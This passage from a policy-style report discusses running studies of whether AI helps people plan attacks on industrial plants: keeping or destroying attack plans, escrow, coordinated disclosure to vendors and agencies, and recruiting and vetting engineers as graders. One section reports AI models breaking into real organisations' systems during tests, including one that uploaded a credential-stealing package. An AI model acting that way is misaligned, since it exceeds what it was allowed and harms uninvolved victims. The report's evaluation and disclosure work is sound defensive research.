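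There is also a scientific reason to keep the plans. A company stands to benefit from reporting that its own model gave no uplift, and outsiders cannot check the grading once the plans are gone. Paskov and colleagues found that documentation was already poor. Expert D, an interviewee, said it was often hard to learn from developers' published reports whether participants had a day or a week for the task. Secrecy is a poor reason to omit this, since knowing how long participants had would not help an attacker.

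How much the destruction of the plans would harm replication depends on what somebody wants to repeat:

- To recalculate the result, they need the scores and the groups, but no plans.
- To regrade the work, they need the plans and the dossier.
- To rerun the study, they need the dossier, the instructions, the scoring rules and new participants, but not the old plans.

Destroying the plans therefore only prevents researchers from grading them again. This is still a loss, because the scores are opinions about attacks that nobody has carried out. Rerunning the study is a poor substitute. Another interviewee, Expert O, told Paskov and colleagues that when reviewers ask for a second model to be tested, the study needs a whole new group of participants. The developer may also have withdrawn the original model by the time the study is rerun.

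The logs also let researchers check what participants did, which several interviewees valued. In a plant study, they could show whether someone in the search-engine group had secretly used an AI model. Researchers can run this check soon after the last session, record the result and then destroy the logs.

The benefit of destroying the plans early is uncertain because it depends on when a leak is most likely. The earlier invented example assumed a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak in each of ten years, so destroying the plans and scores after one year would cut the added expected harm from $60,000 to $6,000. But the risk is unlikely to be so even. Suppose it is 1 per cent in the first year, when participants, facilitators and graders all have access, and 0.1 per cent in each of the next nine, when a single encrypted copy is kept in a safe. The total is then about 1.9 per cent, and destroying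 the plans after the first year avoids only 0.9 points of it. Halving the first-year risk would avoid another 0.5 points.

### Escrow and inspection

Paskov and colleagues report two proposals that would ease this conflict. Expert A recommended advisory boards of scientists and specialists in the field, who could review the information hazards independently. The interviewees also favoured tiered access, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The public might get the design and the average scores, for example, while a government evaluator gets the scoring rules and a few vetted reviewers see the plans. These proposals are sensible but general, and they leave open what happens to the plans once the reviewers have finished. There are three main possibilities:

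| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early destruction | The arithmetic, from the scores | Nobody can ever check the grading |
| Sealed escrow | Anything, if the holders agree to open the file | The plans still exist, and somebody may open them for a bad reason |
| Inspection by a trusted third party, then destruction | The grading, once | Nobody can answer a question that arises later |

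In a sealed escrow, the researchers encrypt the plans and give the file to one organisation. They then split the key into three shares and give each to a different holder, using a method that requires any two shares to open the file. Suppose that over five years each holder has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a share and a 5 per cent chance of losing it, independently of the others. If one holder had the whole key, these would be the chances of exposing it and losing it. With three holders, at least two would have to fail:

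- Chance of exposing the key: 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03 per cent
- Chance of losing it: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent

This large improvement disappears if all three holders keep their shares with the same storage company. Escrow also makes cryptographic erase harder, since the plans remain recoverable until enough holders have destroyed their shares. The agreement should therefore set a date for destroying the shares. It should also state who may ask to open the file and for what reasons.

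For an inspection, outside experts visit the place where the researchers keep the plans and grade a random sample again. The inspectors should choose the sample themselves, and the developer whose model is being tested should not choose the inspectors. They do not need to see every plan. If the original graders had badly misjudged 12 of the 120 plans in the earlier example, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of the 12 about 97 per cent of the time. The inspectors then publish their conclusion, and the researchers destroy the plans. Inspection still means that a few more people read some of the plans.

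Inspection followed by destruction is the best default for a plant study, because it catches most serious grading errors and leaves nothing to steal. Escrow makes more sense when a developer plans to relax a safeguard because the study found no uplift. If that decision later proves to be a mistake, investigators will want to know whether the experts missed something, and the inspectors' sample may not be enough to find out. Destroying a plan early without any outside check is hard to defend unless the plan is so dangerous that even an inspector should not read it. Separate encryption keys for each plan would let the researchers destroy such a plan at once and keep the others, but they would lose the evidence for one of their most important scores.

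None of these arrangements affects what people remember, and a grader who read 40 plans may recall the best of them for years. Secrecy agreements can discourage people from talking, but letting fewer people learn the dangerous parts is more reliable. Researchers can also withhold participants' scores, so that someone who wrote one of the six good plans doesn't learn that it would probably have worked.

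## Telling vendors, operators and government agencies

Keeping the plans secure doesn't fix the weakness a participant described if a plant really has it. Someone who can fix it needs to know about it, usually without seeing the plan. Security researchers use a procedure called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell those who can fix a weakness, and give them time, before telling the public. They developed it mainly for flaws in products, and it is poorly suited to many of the findings of a plant study.

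### How CISA handles a product flaw

In the United States, CISA coordinates disclosure for industrial products, with help from Idaho National Laboratory. Bean (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*, describes the steps that the laboratory's team follows:

1. Report: A researcher or vendor reports a flaw, or the team learns of it from public sources or CISA's own analysis. An analyst checks that it is new and opens a case.
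2. Vendor contact: The analyst puts the researcher in touch with the vendor, preferably through VINCE, CISA's online platform for such cases.
3. Confirmation: The vendor checks whether the flaw is real. If necessary, a test laboratory assesses how serious it is.
4. Fix: The team encourages the vendor to write a patch, which is a software update that removes the flaw. If nobody can write one, the vendor, the researcher or the test laboratory recommends other protective measures. Where possible, the researcher checks that the fix works.
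5. Advisory: The researcher and the vendor review a draft warning, and CISA publishes it. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws.

Vendors and researchers often disagree about how long this process should take. Bean's team mediates between the vendor's development schedule and the researcher's publication deadline, and allows time for customers to install the fix.

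In July 2012, ICS-CERT, the government team whose work CISA later took over, adopted a rule for vendors that did not respond or would not set a reasonable timetable. The rule allowed ICS-CERT to publish 45 days after first contacting the vendor, even if no fix existed, but did not require it to. The security consultant Dale Peterson, who had criticised ICS-CERT for letting vendors choose the date, welcomed this flexibility in *SCADA Vulnerabilities* (2012), a post on his blog.

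CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, even if the vendor is cooperating. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if a technical standard has to change.

Industrial cases have often taken much longer than 45 days. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) cites ICS-CERT's figures for 2015, when it resolved 27 per cent of control-system cases within 50 days and 29 per cent were still unresolved after 200 days. These figures are old, but they cover the kind of flaw that the procedure suits best.

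### The cancelled talk and Project Basecamp

In May 2011, Dillon Beresford of the security company NSS Labs planned to demonstrate flaws in Siemens controllers at a conference in Dallas. He had already reported them to Siemens and ICS-CERT. Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011) reports that he withdrew at the last minute, after talking with both, because he worried about the risk to human life.

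ICS-CERT (2011) said the episode validated coordinated disclosure. The delay gave Siemens time to release a patch for some of the flaws on 10 June, and ICS-CERT confirmed in *Siemens SIMATIC S7-1200 PLC Vulnerabilities* (2011) that it worked. But the cancellation made the flaws famous. Peterson argued in a 2011 post on his blog that the government had turned a small or moderate story into a cause célèbre. He also complained that ICS-CERT had issued a bulletin only to people who signed up for it and accepted restrictions on sharing it.

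Beresford presented his findings that summer at Black Hat, a much larger conference, while some of the flaws still had no patch. ICS-CERT (2011) explained that the industry designed its equipment so that different systems could work together, and that patching some devices might interrupt communications and cause operators to lose control of the process. Delaying the talk further would not have solved that problem quickly.

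Peterson's company, Digital Bond, took the opposite approach in January 2012. Six researchers in its Project Basecamp assessed six widely used industrial controllers and presented the flaws at the company's own conference without first telling the vendors or ICS-CERT. They also released software for attacking one of the products. ICS-CERT warned in *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* that the release increased the potential for attacks and could help less skilled attackers. Threatpost's *More from Basecamp* reports that Kevin Hemsley of ICS-CERT questioned Peterson about going public before notifying the vendors.

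Peterson gave his reasons in Rapid7's *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices* (2012), the press release announcing the attack software. He said such attacks had existed in theory for years but were "difficult to demonstrate to a Plant Manager", and he hoped the tools would help security staff push vendors to act.

Wightman (2012), one of the Basecamp researchers, replied to critics that the vendors had already had years to respond. One had known about a weakness since 2006, and researchers had demonstrated serious problems in another's product in 2009. The team refused a request from the Department of Homeland Security to hold back a tool so that the second vendor could work on a fix.

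Wightman's argument is a good reason to disclose that a vendor has ignored a serious flaw, but a weaker reason to give everyone working attack software. Chemical Facility Security News (2012) accepted that the tools would help operators and inspectors test equipment, but concluded that the team had "significantly lowered the knowledge threshold" for an attack. This criticism is more persuasive because the blog's author generally favoured open discussion of weaknesses and also wrote, unpaid, for Digital Bond's blog.

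Publishing an attack plan is harder to justify than publishing the Basecamp software. An operator could use the software to check its own controllers, but could not test anything with a plan for someone else's plant.

### Where an attack plan does not fit

CISA's procedure starts with a flaw in a product, and an attack plan might not rely on one. Forescout, an industrial security company, notes that several well-known attackers manipulated controllers through functions that engineers use legitimately. A vendor told about a plan of this kind could correctly reply that its product was working as intended.

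A weakness found in one product may be shared across the industry. One Basecamp finding concerned a communications standard that equipment from about 300 vendors might use. Chemical Facility Security News (2013) asked whether ICS-CERT would give all 300 the usual 45 days' notice.

The finding may also be impossible to confirm. A vendor can test a reported software flaw on its own equipment, but the only evidence that an attack plan would work is the graders' opinion. Before notifying anyone, researchers should ask an engineer who did not grade the plan to check its key part, using calculations or a simulation where possible.

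An operator that has to rebuild part of its plant could not meet a 45-day deadline. But long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the weakness themselves, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

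If the chance of that is 1 per cent a month, it adds up to about 3 per cent over the three months that a vendor might need to write a patch, and about 45 per cent over the five years that rebuilding part of a plant might take. Operators therefore need to hear about the weakness early, so that they can take temporary measures, such as closer monitoring, long before they can remove it.

A fictional plant has no operator to warn, but real plants may share its weakness. In the earlier example, an attack plan for an invented waterworks also fitted about 75 of a country's 2,000 mid-sized water plants, and the researchers would not know which ones. They could warn all 2,000, but according to the CISA guide, an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of a leak is 7 per cent with 75 operators and 86 per cent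 with 2,000. A warning to the whole sector should therefore contain only information that the researchers could accept becoming public.

### Four kinds of finding

Researchers can sort most of what they find into four kinds, which need different recipients:

| Finding | Whom to tell first | Whom to tell later |
|---|---|---|
| Product flaw, such as an error in a controller's software | The vendor, directly or through CISA | Everyone, in an advisory |
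| Common design weakness, which many plants or products share | CISA and the body responsible for the standard or design | Operators, through the sector's information-sharing centre |
| Site weakness, which exists at one real plant | That plant's operator | Usually nobody, unless the operator does not act |
| AI model behaviour, such as help that the model's safeguards should have blocked | The model's developer | Government testers, and the public in general terms |

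When a design weakness is common, somebody has to work out who is affected. Sector information-sharing centres are useful for this because operators already belong to them. WaterISAC, the centre for the American water industry, sends its members CISA's guidance with notes on how to use it. Such a centre could tell operators which protective measures to take and invite those with a certain type of plant to ask for the full explanation, so that it goes only to the operators that need it.

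A weakness at a single site, such as a wrongly configured device, rarely belongs in a public advisory. CERT/CC says that people often report such problems directly to the operator, and that public disclosure is less common. But a small waterworks may have nobody to receive the report. WaterISAC suggests that utilities with public websites adapt CISA's advice so that outsiders can report problems in good faith. If an operator does not answer, researchers can ask CISA or the plant's regulator to contact it.

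AI model behaviour fits existing procedures least well. The CISA guide defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration. A chatbot that correctly explains an industrial process to a would-be attacker hardly fits that definition. The developer needs to know which version of the model the participants used, what kind of help it gave and how often its safeguards failed. It may not need the transcripts, which can contain the same engineering details as the attack plans. If the model's weights are public, the developer can improve only later versions, so warning defenders matters more.

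One attack plan can contain several kinds of finding, which researchers can report separately so that no recipient holds the whole plan. Suppose the best plan for the invented waterworks relies on a flaw in a controller and a common plant design, both of which the AI model explained. The vendor can fix the flaw without knowing the rest of the plan, and the model's developer can strengthen its safeguards without learning which design is weak. The vendor might underestimate the flaw because it cannot see the consequences, so the researchers should give it an engineer's assessment of how serious they would be.

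### What Forescout and Frenos disclosed

In September 2026, Forescout published a test in which a researcher used Claude to adapt an existing attack on one WAGO controller to work on a similar WAGO model. The final stage cost about $536 in model use and took eight and a half hours, and the researcher had to correct Claude repeatedly. When they tried to extend the attack, they permanently disabled the controller. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude needed help deciding what to exploit and how.

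The attack used a flaw that Forescout had found in earlier research. The original advisory had listed the second controller as vulnerable, so WAGO's customers already had a warning. But a working attack makes it more urgent to address an old flaw, especially since Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers had targeted water utilities in 12 states only weeks before.

Claude also pointed to what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw, which Forescout set aside for investigation. Forescout does not say whether it told WAGO about this possible flaw, or whether it told Anthropic what Claude had helped to do. A vendor should hear about a possible new flaw before the public does, because attackers can learn where to look from even a brief mention.

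Frenos disclosed less. Sabin reports that it did not name the AI models it had tested, even those that usually succeeded. Naming them would have shown attackers which models to use, but it would also have let customers ask the developers how they were responding and let other researchers check the result.

Withholding the models' names probably protects plants only for a while, since a capable attacker can also try ten models. Frenos could tell the developers privately, give them a few months to add safeguards and then publish the names. Sabin does not say whether Frenos contacted the developers. If it did not, they may not know that the result concerns their models, though they are best placed to make them safer.

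### When a test harms a real organisation

Anthropic had a more urgent duty to give notice because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests, in one case after confusion over a fictional company's name. An organisation whose systems have been breached needs to know at once which ones the model entered and what it took, and there is no reason to delay notice until a fix is ready.

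Anthropic began reviewing its old test runs on 23 July 2026, identified three incidents the next day and tried to notify the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach the third, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also reports.

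The first notices went out four days after the review began, which is fairly quick. But the organisations had gone without a warning since the tests, because nobody had been watching for such intrusions. In the earlier OpenAI case, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI took roughly a week after the reported escape to realise that its own test was responsible. By then, the affected organisation had contacted the FBI.

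Publishing before reaching the third organisation was defensible because Anthropic did not name it, and other companies could check their own tests for the same mistake. Finding everyone who should be warned can also be difficult. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) describes how a model uploaded a malicious software package that then ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the package stole its credentials. The owners of the other 14 also had good reason to want a warning.

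Anthropic later arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. Anthropic says METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and that its employees may share confidential information with METR. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Such an investigation can check whether the developer has found all the victims, which the victims cannot do.

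Researchers studying attacks on plants need a quick way to alert operators, because an accidental command to a real waterworks could affect the water within minutes. Before testing an AI agent, they should find out how to reach a utility's control room at night and decide who would telephone. If the agent reaches a real plant, they should disconnect the agent, telephone the operator and send a complete record of what it did. They can inform CISA afterwards.

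### A weakness that nobody can patch quickly

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects stored data and communications. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

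An encryption method may be built into millions of products, so replacing it can take years. CERT/CC's policy allows for this by extending its disclosure deadline when a standard has to change. The two companies told the public that the weaknesses existed but withheld the details. Researchers who find a design weakness common to water plants could reasonably do the same.

The comparison is less helpful for finding a remedy. A standards agency can choose one new method of encryption for everyone to adopt, while each waterworks needs a fix that suits its own layout, budget and opportunities to shut down. Mathematicians can also check a cryptographic attack by proof, so a government can be fairly sure that it is real, whereas an official who receives an attack plan for a plant has to rely on engineers' opinions.

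Reporting to a government can also affect the research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause this work and limit any more of it to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. A university team with a government grant might find it much harder than two of the world's largest AI companies to disagree publicly with an intelligence agency.

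### Agreeing on a contact before the study starts

It is usually better for researchers to agree on a contact at CISA, or its equivalent in another country, before recruiting anyone than to look for the right official after they find a flaw. The contact can say what the agency wants to receive and set up a secure channel, and the researchers will not have to explain the whole study while a real plant is at risk. The agency may also know that a vendor is already working on the same flaw.

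The agency might still be slow. In the 2015 figures, even ordinary product flaws could take more than six months, and the agency could easily give low priority to a strange report about a fictional waterworks. Private companies set their own deadlines partly for this reason. Dragos, for instance, gives vendors 28 days to acknowledge a report. Researchers running a plant study can set deadlines for the agency as well.

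Suppression is a more serious risk, and it can happen without a legal order. Beresford, for example, cancelled his talk although nobody forced him to. Researchers who depend on an agency for funding or introductions to operators may agree to a request they would otherwise refuse. An agency may also not want the public to learn that plants it oversees are easy to attack, and one that collects intelligence may have its own uses for a weakness.

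Part of the risk is that an agency could control what gets published. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, anyone who submits a report accepts that CERT/CC has the final say over what appears on its website and may publish nothing. That is reasonable for CERT/CC's own advisories, but an agency should not have the same power over a study's results, because a finding of no uplift could embarrass an official who has warned about AI as much as a finding of uplift would embarrass a developer.

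A short written agreement can deal with most of these problems:

- The agency receives a description of each weakness and the possible remedies. It does not receive the attack plans or scores unless it explains why it needs them.
- The agency replies within three working days. The CISA guide suggests a similar period for vendors answering researchers.
- The agency has 30 days to object to technical details in the paper. It cannot veto the comparison between the AI group and the search-engine group.
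- If the two sides disagree about a detail, an engineer whom both accepted before the study decides. The researchers leave the detail out until then.
- The paper says that the agreement exists and whether the agency asked for changes.

The researchers should refuse blanket nondisclosure agreements. CISA's guide advises vendors against them, so CISA would have little reason to object. An agreement covering only the attack plans and the unfixed weaknesses would protect plants just as well.

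This kind of agreement is worth having for any study of a real plant or a realistic fictional one. It matters less if participants work on a simulation whose physics is unlike any real plant's, since they will probably find nothing an operator could use.

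## Recruiting engineers who work for plant operators

Many of the engineers who could help with a plant study work for the companies at risk, and their contracts usually require them to keep some of what they know secret.

### Three roles, three audiences

An operator's engineer may fill any of three roles in a study:

- A scenario writer helps to produce the plant dossier and reveals how plants are built and run, possibly including details of the employer's own. Every participant and grader reads the result, so this role has the largest audience.
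- A participant writes an attack plan and reveals how a knowledgeable person would damage a plant. Facilitators and graders read the plan, and the company that supplies the AI model may keep the conversations.
- A grader scores the plans and reveals, mostly to the research team, which of them would probably work. Graders also learn the most, because each of them reads many plans.

Researchers rarely need current plant engineers as participants, because a study of novices, like Amazon's, excludes experts. A study of whether AI would help a disgruntled employee would need them, but it would carry the greatest risk of teaching an insider something dangerous. To write scenarios, researchers can often use textbooks and a retired engineer instead of a current one. Current engineers are hardest to replace as graders, because judging whether a plan would work today requires knowing how plants run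 now.

### Conflicts of interest and conflicts of duty

An engineer has a conflict of interest if a personal stake in the result could bias their judgement. For example, a grader whose department has applied for a security grant might benefit if the plans look dangerous, while one responsible for the plant's defences might prefer the plans to look harmless.

Engineers who work for plant operators can face a conflict of duty, meaning that they have two obligations and cannot meet both. They owe secrecy to their employer and candour to the study. Removing their personal stake does not resolve the conflict, because even a completely impartial engineer can face it.

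Suppose a grader reads a plan that looks weak on paper, but she knows it would work at her own plant because of a fault her employer has kept secret. If she scores it highly, she uses the secret and hints at it, while a low score misleads the study. She could decline to grade it, but if she declines only plans like this one, anyone who sees which plans she declined can guess why.

Researchers can hide which plans an engineer declines to grade by reassigning others at random. If the grading platform randomly reassigns 6 of her 40 plans and she declines 2 of the rest, the records show 8 reassigned plans, and only the 2 she declined reveal anything about her employer. She should not have to give a reason for declining, because the reason itself might be confidential.

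### Whether to ask the employer

The dilemma over the employer's consent runs as follows:

1. A plant study needs knowledge that people mostly gain by working in plants.
2. Serving engineers hold some of this knowledge in confidence.
3. A serving engineer can join the study either with or without the employer's permission.
4. If anyone asks for permission, the employer learns who may take part. It can then press the engineer to refuse, to agree or to favour a certain result.
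5. If nobody asks, the engineer risks dismissal or a lawsuit for breach of contract, and may disclose trade secrets or legally protected information.
6. Therefore, a serving engineer who joins the study takes a personal risk either way.

People who have left the industry still know a great deal about it, so the argument does not show that a study needs current engineers. But researchers who do recruit current engineers cannot easily avoid the dilemma.

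Employers can press engineers to take part or to stay out. A manager who wants good relations with a government funder may volunteer an engineer, who then finds it awkward to refuse. The company could instead give all its engineers general permission to take part in their own time, and promise not to ask who did. This helps keep an engineer's choice private at a company with 60 process engineers, but does little at a waterworks with two.

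Researchers can easily underestimate the risk of recruiting engineers without asking their employers, because nobody intends to disclose anything. An engineer who explains why a plan would fail may reveal an employer's secrets while believing the explanation draws only on general skill. Asking for numerical scores without comments reduces this risk, but an engineer's contract may still forbid outside work of any kind.

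Recruiting an engineer without asking the plant operator for permission is harder to defend. The engineer could be fired for taking part, a much greater loss than the researchers would probably face if they had to do without a grader. The researchers would also be relying on the engineer to keep the study secret after the engineer had broken a secrecy agreement with the operator.

### How earlier studies recruited

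For Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people through professors, university mailing lists and social media. The 2,000 or more who registered gave their citizenship, age, military and organisational affiliations, coursework, and experience with language models. Staff vetted every registration by hand to confirm that people met the entry criteria, but the paper describes no security check and does not explain how Amazon used the information on citizenship.

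Amazon found its graders through a similar network. A technical grader could qualify through advanced academic training or weapons expertise or, for radiological and nuclear plans, through decades of technical work in a nuclear reactor setting. Mostly the same experts covered those two subjects, so grading them depended on roughly a dozen specialists. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many had worked at reactors, whether any still did, or whether their employers had agreed to their taking part.

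Participants used the model under a false name, FarSite, which hid its developer's identity and kept their opinions of the company from affecting their work. But an operator's engineer would have trouble recognising a conflict of interest without knowing whose product was being tested, since the employer might be one of the developer's customers or investors. Someone outside the research team could check for such ties before the study without telling the engineer the developer's name.

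Two 2025 studies recruited people who protect industrial systems. One of them, *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025), examined how such people recognise signs of an attack. The researchers first asked ten experts to take part in interviews or focus groups, and all ten declined. The experts cited company privacy policies and the danger of revealing weaknesses or proprietary security measures. Some also feared legal trouble under European data protection law.

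Asiri and colleagues therefore switched to anonymous online surveys. They invited 76 people to the first survey and 44 declined, some because they thought the questions were sensitive. They invited 55 to the second and 20 took part, bringing the total to 52 participants. The researchers found many of the candidates on LinkedIn, so they presumably knew where most of them worked, even though the answers were anonymous. Their university's ethics board approved the study, and participants consented by submitting their answers. The paper doesn't mention getting permission from employers.

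That was reasonable for an anonymous survey, in which people could leave out anything confidential. Researchers running a plant study cannot do the same, because they have to know who has read the attack plans. They can still keep an engineer's identity from the public and perhaps from the employer.

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners about how they deal with alarms and whether AI could help. These topics are probably easier to discuss than how an attack might succeed. The abstract does not mention employers or confidentiality. It lists low trust in vendors' technology among the barriers to adopting AI, so a security vendor running a plant study might struggle to recruit the same people.

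The many refusals in the survey study suggest that engineers who volunteer for a plant study could be unusual. Engineers who take secrecy most seriously are probably the most likely to decline, so the graders might be more relaxed about secrecy than their colleagues.

### Training insiders and vetting them

An engineer who wanted to damage a plant would already have much of the process knowledge that outside attackers lack, but could still learn from taking part in a study. A participant would practise planning a whole attack and might learn to use AI for the hacking, and a grader would read other people's best ideas.

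The risk of recruiting someone who would misuse what the study taught grows with the number of recruits. If one engineer in 5,000 would ever do so (an invented figure), the chance that the study includes at least one such person is about 0.4 per cent with 20 graders and about 4 per cent with 200 participants.

Background checks are an obvious precaution, but they work poorly when almost every applicant is harmless. Suppose one engineer in 5,000 is dangerous, 2,000 engineers apply, and a check flags half of the dangerous applicants and 2 per cent of the others. There would be an average of 0.4 dangerous applicants, and the check would catch an average of 0.2. It would also flag about 40 harmless people, or 200 for every dangerous one it caught.

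Such a check might cover an applicant's debts, politics and relatives abroad. A false alarm could damage an engineer's career if the employer heard about it. The files would also be worth stealing, because they would list people with access to industrial plants and their exploitable personal problems. Such records accumulate quickly. In Amazon's study, roughly 1,500 of the people who registered do not appear in the results, and the paper does not report how long Amazon kept their details.

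Researchers can collect much less personal information by checking only the 20 or so people they have chosen as graders, and by having an outside firm report only a yes or no and then delete its file. Citizenship may matter if export controls apply to the materials, but it is poor evidence of whether someone is trustworthy. Limiting how many plans each grader reads protects against misuse by any grader, including one who passes the check and has a change of mind years later.

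### The sponsor's stake

Whoever pays for a study often chooses the engineers and may want them to reach a certain conclusion. Security firms have a reason to prefer alarming results, because they sell protection. Frenos, for example, sells simulated attacks on its customers' networks. It advertises its "56 years of combined asset owner and operator experience" in a press release, CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*, so its engineers' backgrounds are part of the sales pitch. Frenos withheld the names of the models it tested, although a co-founder says in the same release that security teams should not have to trust "black-box AI" blindly.

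A former employee of an operator can make such findings more persuasive. Sabin quotes Steve Swick, once the top security executive at the utility American Electric Power, who told reporters at a briefing that the clock was moving faster than ever. She does not say whether he has a financial tie to Frenos. He may have none, but readers need to know, because he seems to speak for operators and his opinion carries weight partly for that reason.

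Booz Allen, whose laboratory tests Pogorelec described, has a similar interest. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 security assessments of industrial systems. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the company's separate study of general hacking, urged the United States to put critical infrastructure on "a binding readiness clock", which would probably bring the company more customers. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* reports that the company also added a defensive product to its range, and that its countermeasures cut AI attackers' success by more than 95 per cent in the company's own tests.

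None of this shows that the results are wrong, and security firms sometimes publish findings that are bad for sales. Forescout also sells industrial security, but its test of Claude made AI-assisted attacks look slow and expensive. Kovacs (2026) also covered that test in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*.

AI developers that test their own models usually want results that allow a release. Amazon still reported material uplift for radiological weapons, which counts in its favour. But Amazon also chose the rule for deciding what uplift was material. A model that greatly helped people write new plans would still have passed if it did not help them revise old ones. Gupta and colleagues defend this rule as protection against statistical noise. They give detailed scores for the first test but report the more reassuring retest in one sentence.

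Low scores don't always serve a developer's interests, because developers can also benefit from showing that a model is powerful. Anthropic, for example, praised Claude's "notable resourcefulness" in a simulated attack on critical infrastructure in summer 2025.

Operators would generally prefer to hear that their plants are safe. Help Net Security reports on a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Every industrial security chief who answered said the plant would keep running if attackers completely compromised its office systems. Engineers were less sure, possibly because they know more about the machinery. Whatever the reason, an operator that nominates graders could change the scores by sending managers instead of engineers.

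Public bodies have no product to sell, so they have less reason to hide whose model failed, though they may want a striking result that attracts attention or money. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the four platforms that gave plans to US government auditors. In October 2026, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency recommended independent testing of advanced AI, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, so developers can still rely on their own tests.

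### Bias that blinding misses

Graders can hide the uplift even when they do not know which plans used AI and so cannot deliberately favour one group. Suppose fair scores would average 6 out of 10 with AI and 4 without it. Taking one point off every plan leaves the difference at 2 points. But a grader who halves every score, perhaps out of loyalty to an employer that insists its plants are safe, lowers the averages to 3 and 2. The difference is then 1 point, about the minimum that Amazon counted as material.

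An alarmist grader can have the same effect by giving almost every plan a 9 or 10. That would make AI look less helpful, but the plants more vulnerable. Researchers can detect both habits by having all graders score a few of the same plans and comparing the spread of each grader's scores.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retired engineers | No employer can dismiss them or press them to take part | Secrecy duties may continue, knowledge goes out of date, and some still consult for operators |
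| Engineers from another sector | They know few of the target industry's secrets | They may misjudge an unfamiliar process |
| A ban on plants they have worked at | They cannot grade attacks on a site they know from the inside | Other plants may have nearly the same design |
| Employer letters | The engineer has written permission | The employer knows who asked, and may attach conditions |
| Independent graders | The sponsor does not choose or pay the people who judge its product | Few people are qualified, and many know the sponsor already |
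| Published declarations | Readers can allow for a known interest | The interest may still affect the scores |

Recent retirees are the best default for grading, because they avoid most of the dilemma over employer consent with only a modest loss of accuracy. Researchers should ask about pensions, shares and consulting work, since a retired engineer can still depend financially on an operator. One or two serving engineers can then correct any outdated judgements.

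Engineers from another sector are more useful for checking a plan's general logic than for estimating whether it would work. For example, an engineer who has spent a career in food processing could judge whether an attacker had thought about being noticed, but might badly misjudge how a water plant would respond.

Qualified people are expensive to recruit. An interviewee whose team studied AI in legal work told Paskov and colleagues that it had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Using engineering students to save money in a plant study could ruin the grading, since a student may find a plan convincing for the same reasons the novice who wrote it did.

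Declaring a commercial interest takes little effort and is worth doing, but readers still have to guess how much the interest affected the work. The security company Dragos declares in its *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) that it sponsored an earlier SANS survey. For a webcast on AI threats to industrial systems, SANS (2026) announced that a product-marketing director from the security company OPSWAT would help to present new survey data. Viewers could see the commercial interest but couldn't tell whether it had affected the survey's questions.

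Researchers also have good reason not to name the graders in a plant study, who have read the attack plans. They can publish the graders' competing interests without names, and an outside reviewer can check the full list of names and interests.

Independent graders are of little use if the sponsor can suppress their conclusions. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish, but they add that researchers who depend on a developer may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract. Graders should therefore settle publication rights before accepting the sponsor's money or access to its model.

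### A serving water engineer

One hypothetical recruit is a process engineer at a company that supplies water to about 150,000 people. Researchers want her to grade 40 attack plans for a composite water plant based on four real plants. They already have several retired graders, but none has worked in a plant in the past three years.

The researchers begin with a conflict check, because the engineer may know one of the four source plants. She gives a list of everywhere she has worked to a custodian outside the research team, who compares it with the confidential list of sources. The custodian finds that she has worked at none of the plants and that her employer owns none. If there had been a match, the custodian would have turned her down without giving a reason, since the reason could reveal which plants the researchers had used.

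The engineer's contract requires her to get permission for outside paid work. The researchers leave that request to her and give her a short description of the study, which she can show to her manager or to a lawyer whose fee the study pays. In it, they state plainly that graders will read plans for attacks on a fictional water plant. If they called the work "a review of safety exercises", her employer might approve it sooner but would not have agreed to what she would actually be doing.

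The company agrees to sign a letter with four terms:

- Any of its engineers may take part in their own time.
- The company will not ask who took part, what they read or how they scored it.
- Nobody will suffer for refusing or withdrawing.
- Engineers may not use or disclose the company's confidential information.

The engineer's manager knows that she asked, but not whether she went ahead, so she can still change her mind without explaining herself. The company also wants to read the paper before publication and remove anything that makes water plants look unsafe. The researchers refuse and offer the company only the security warnings that any affected operator would receive.

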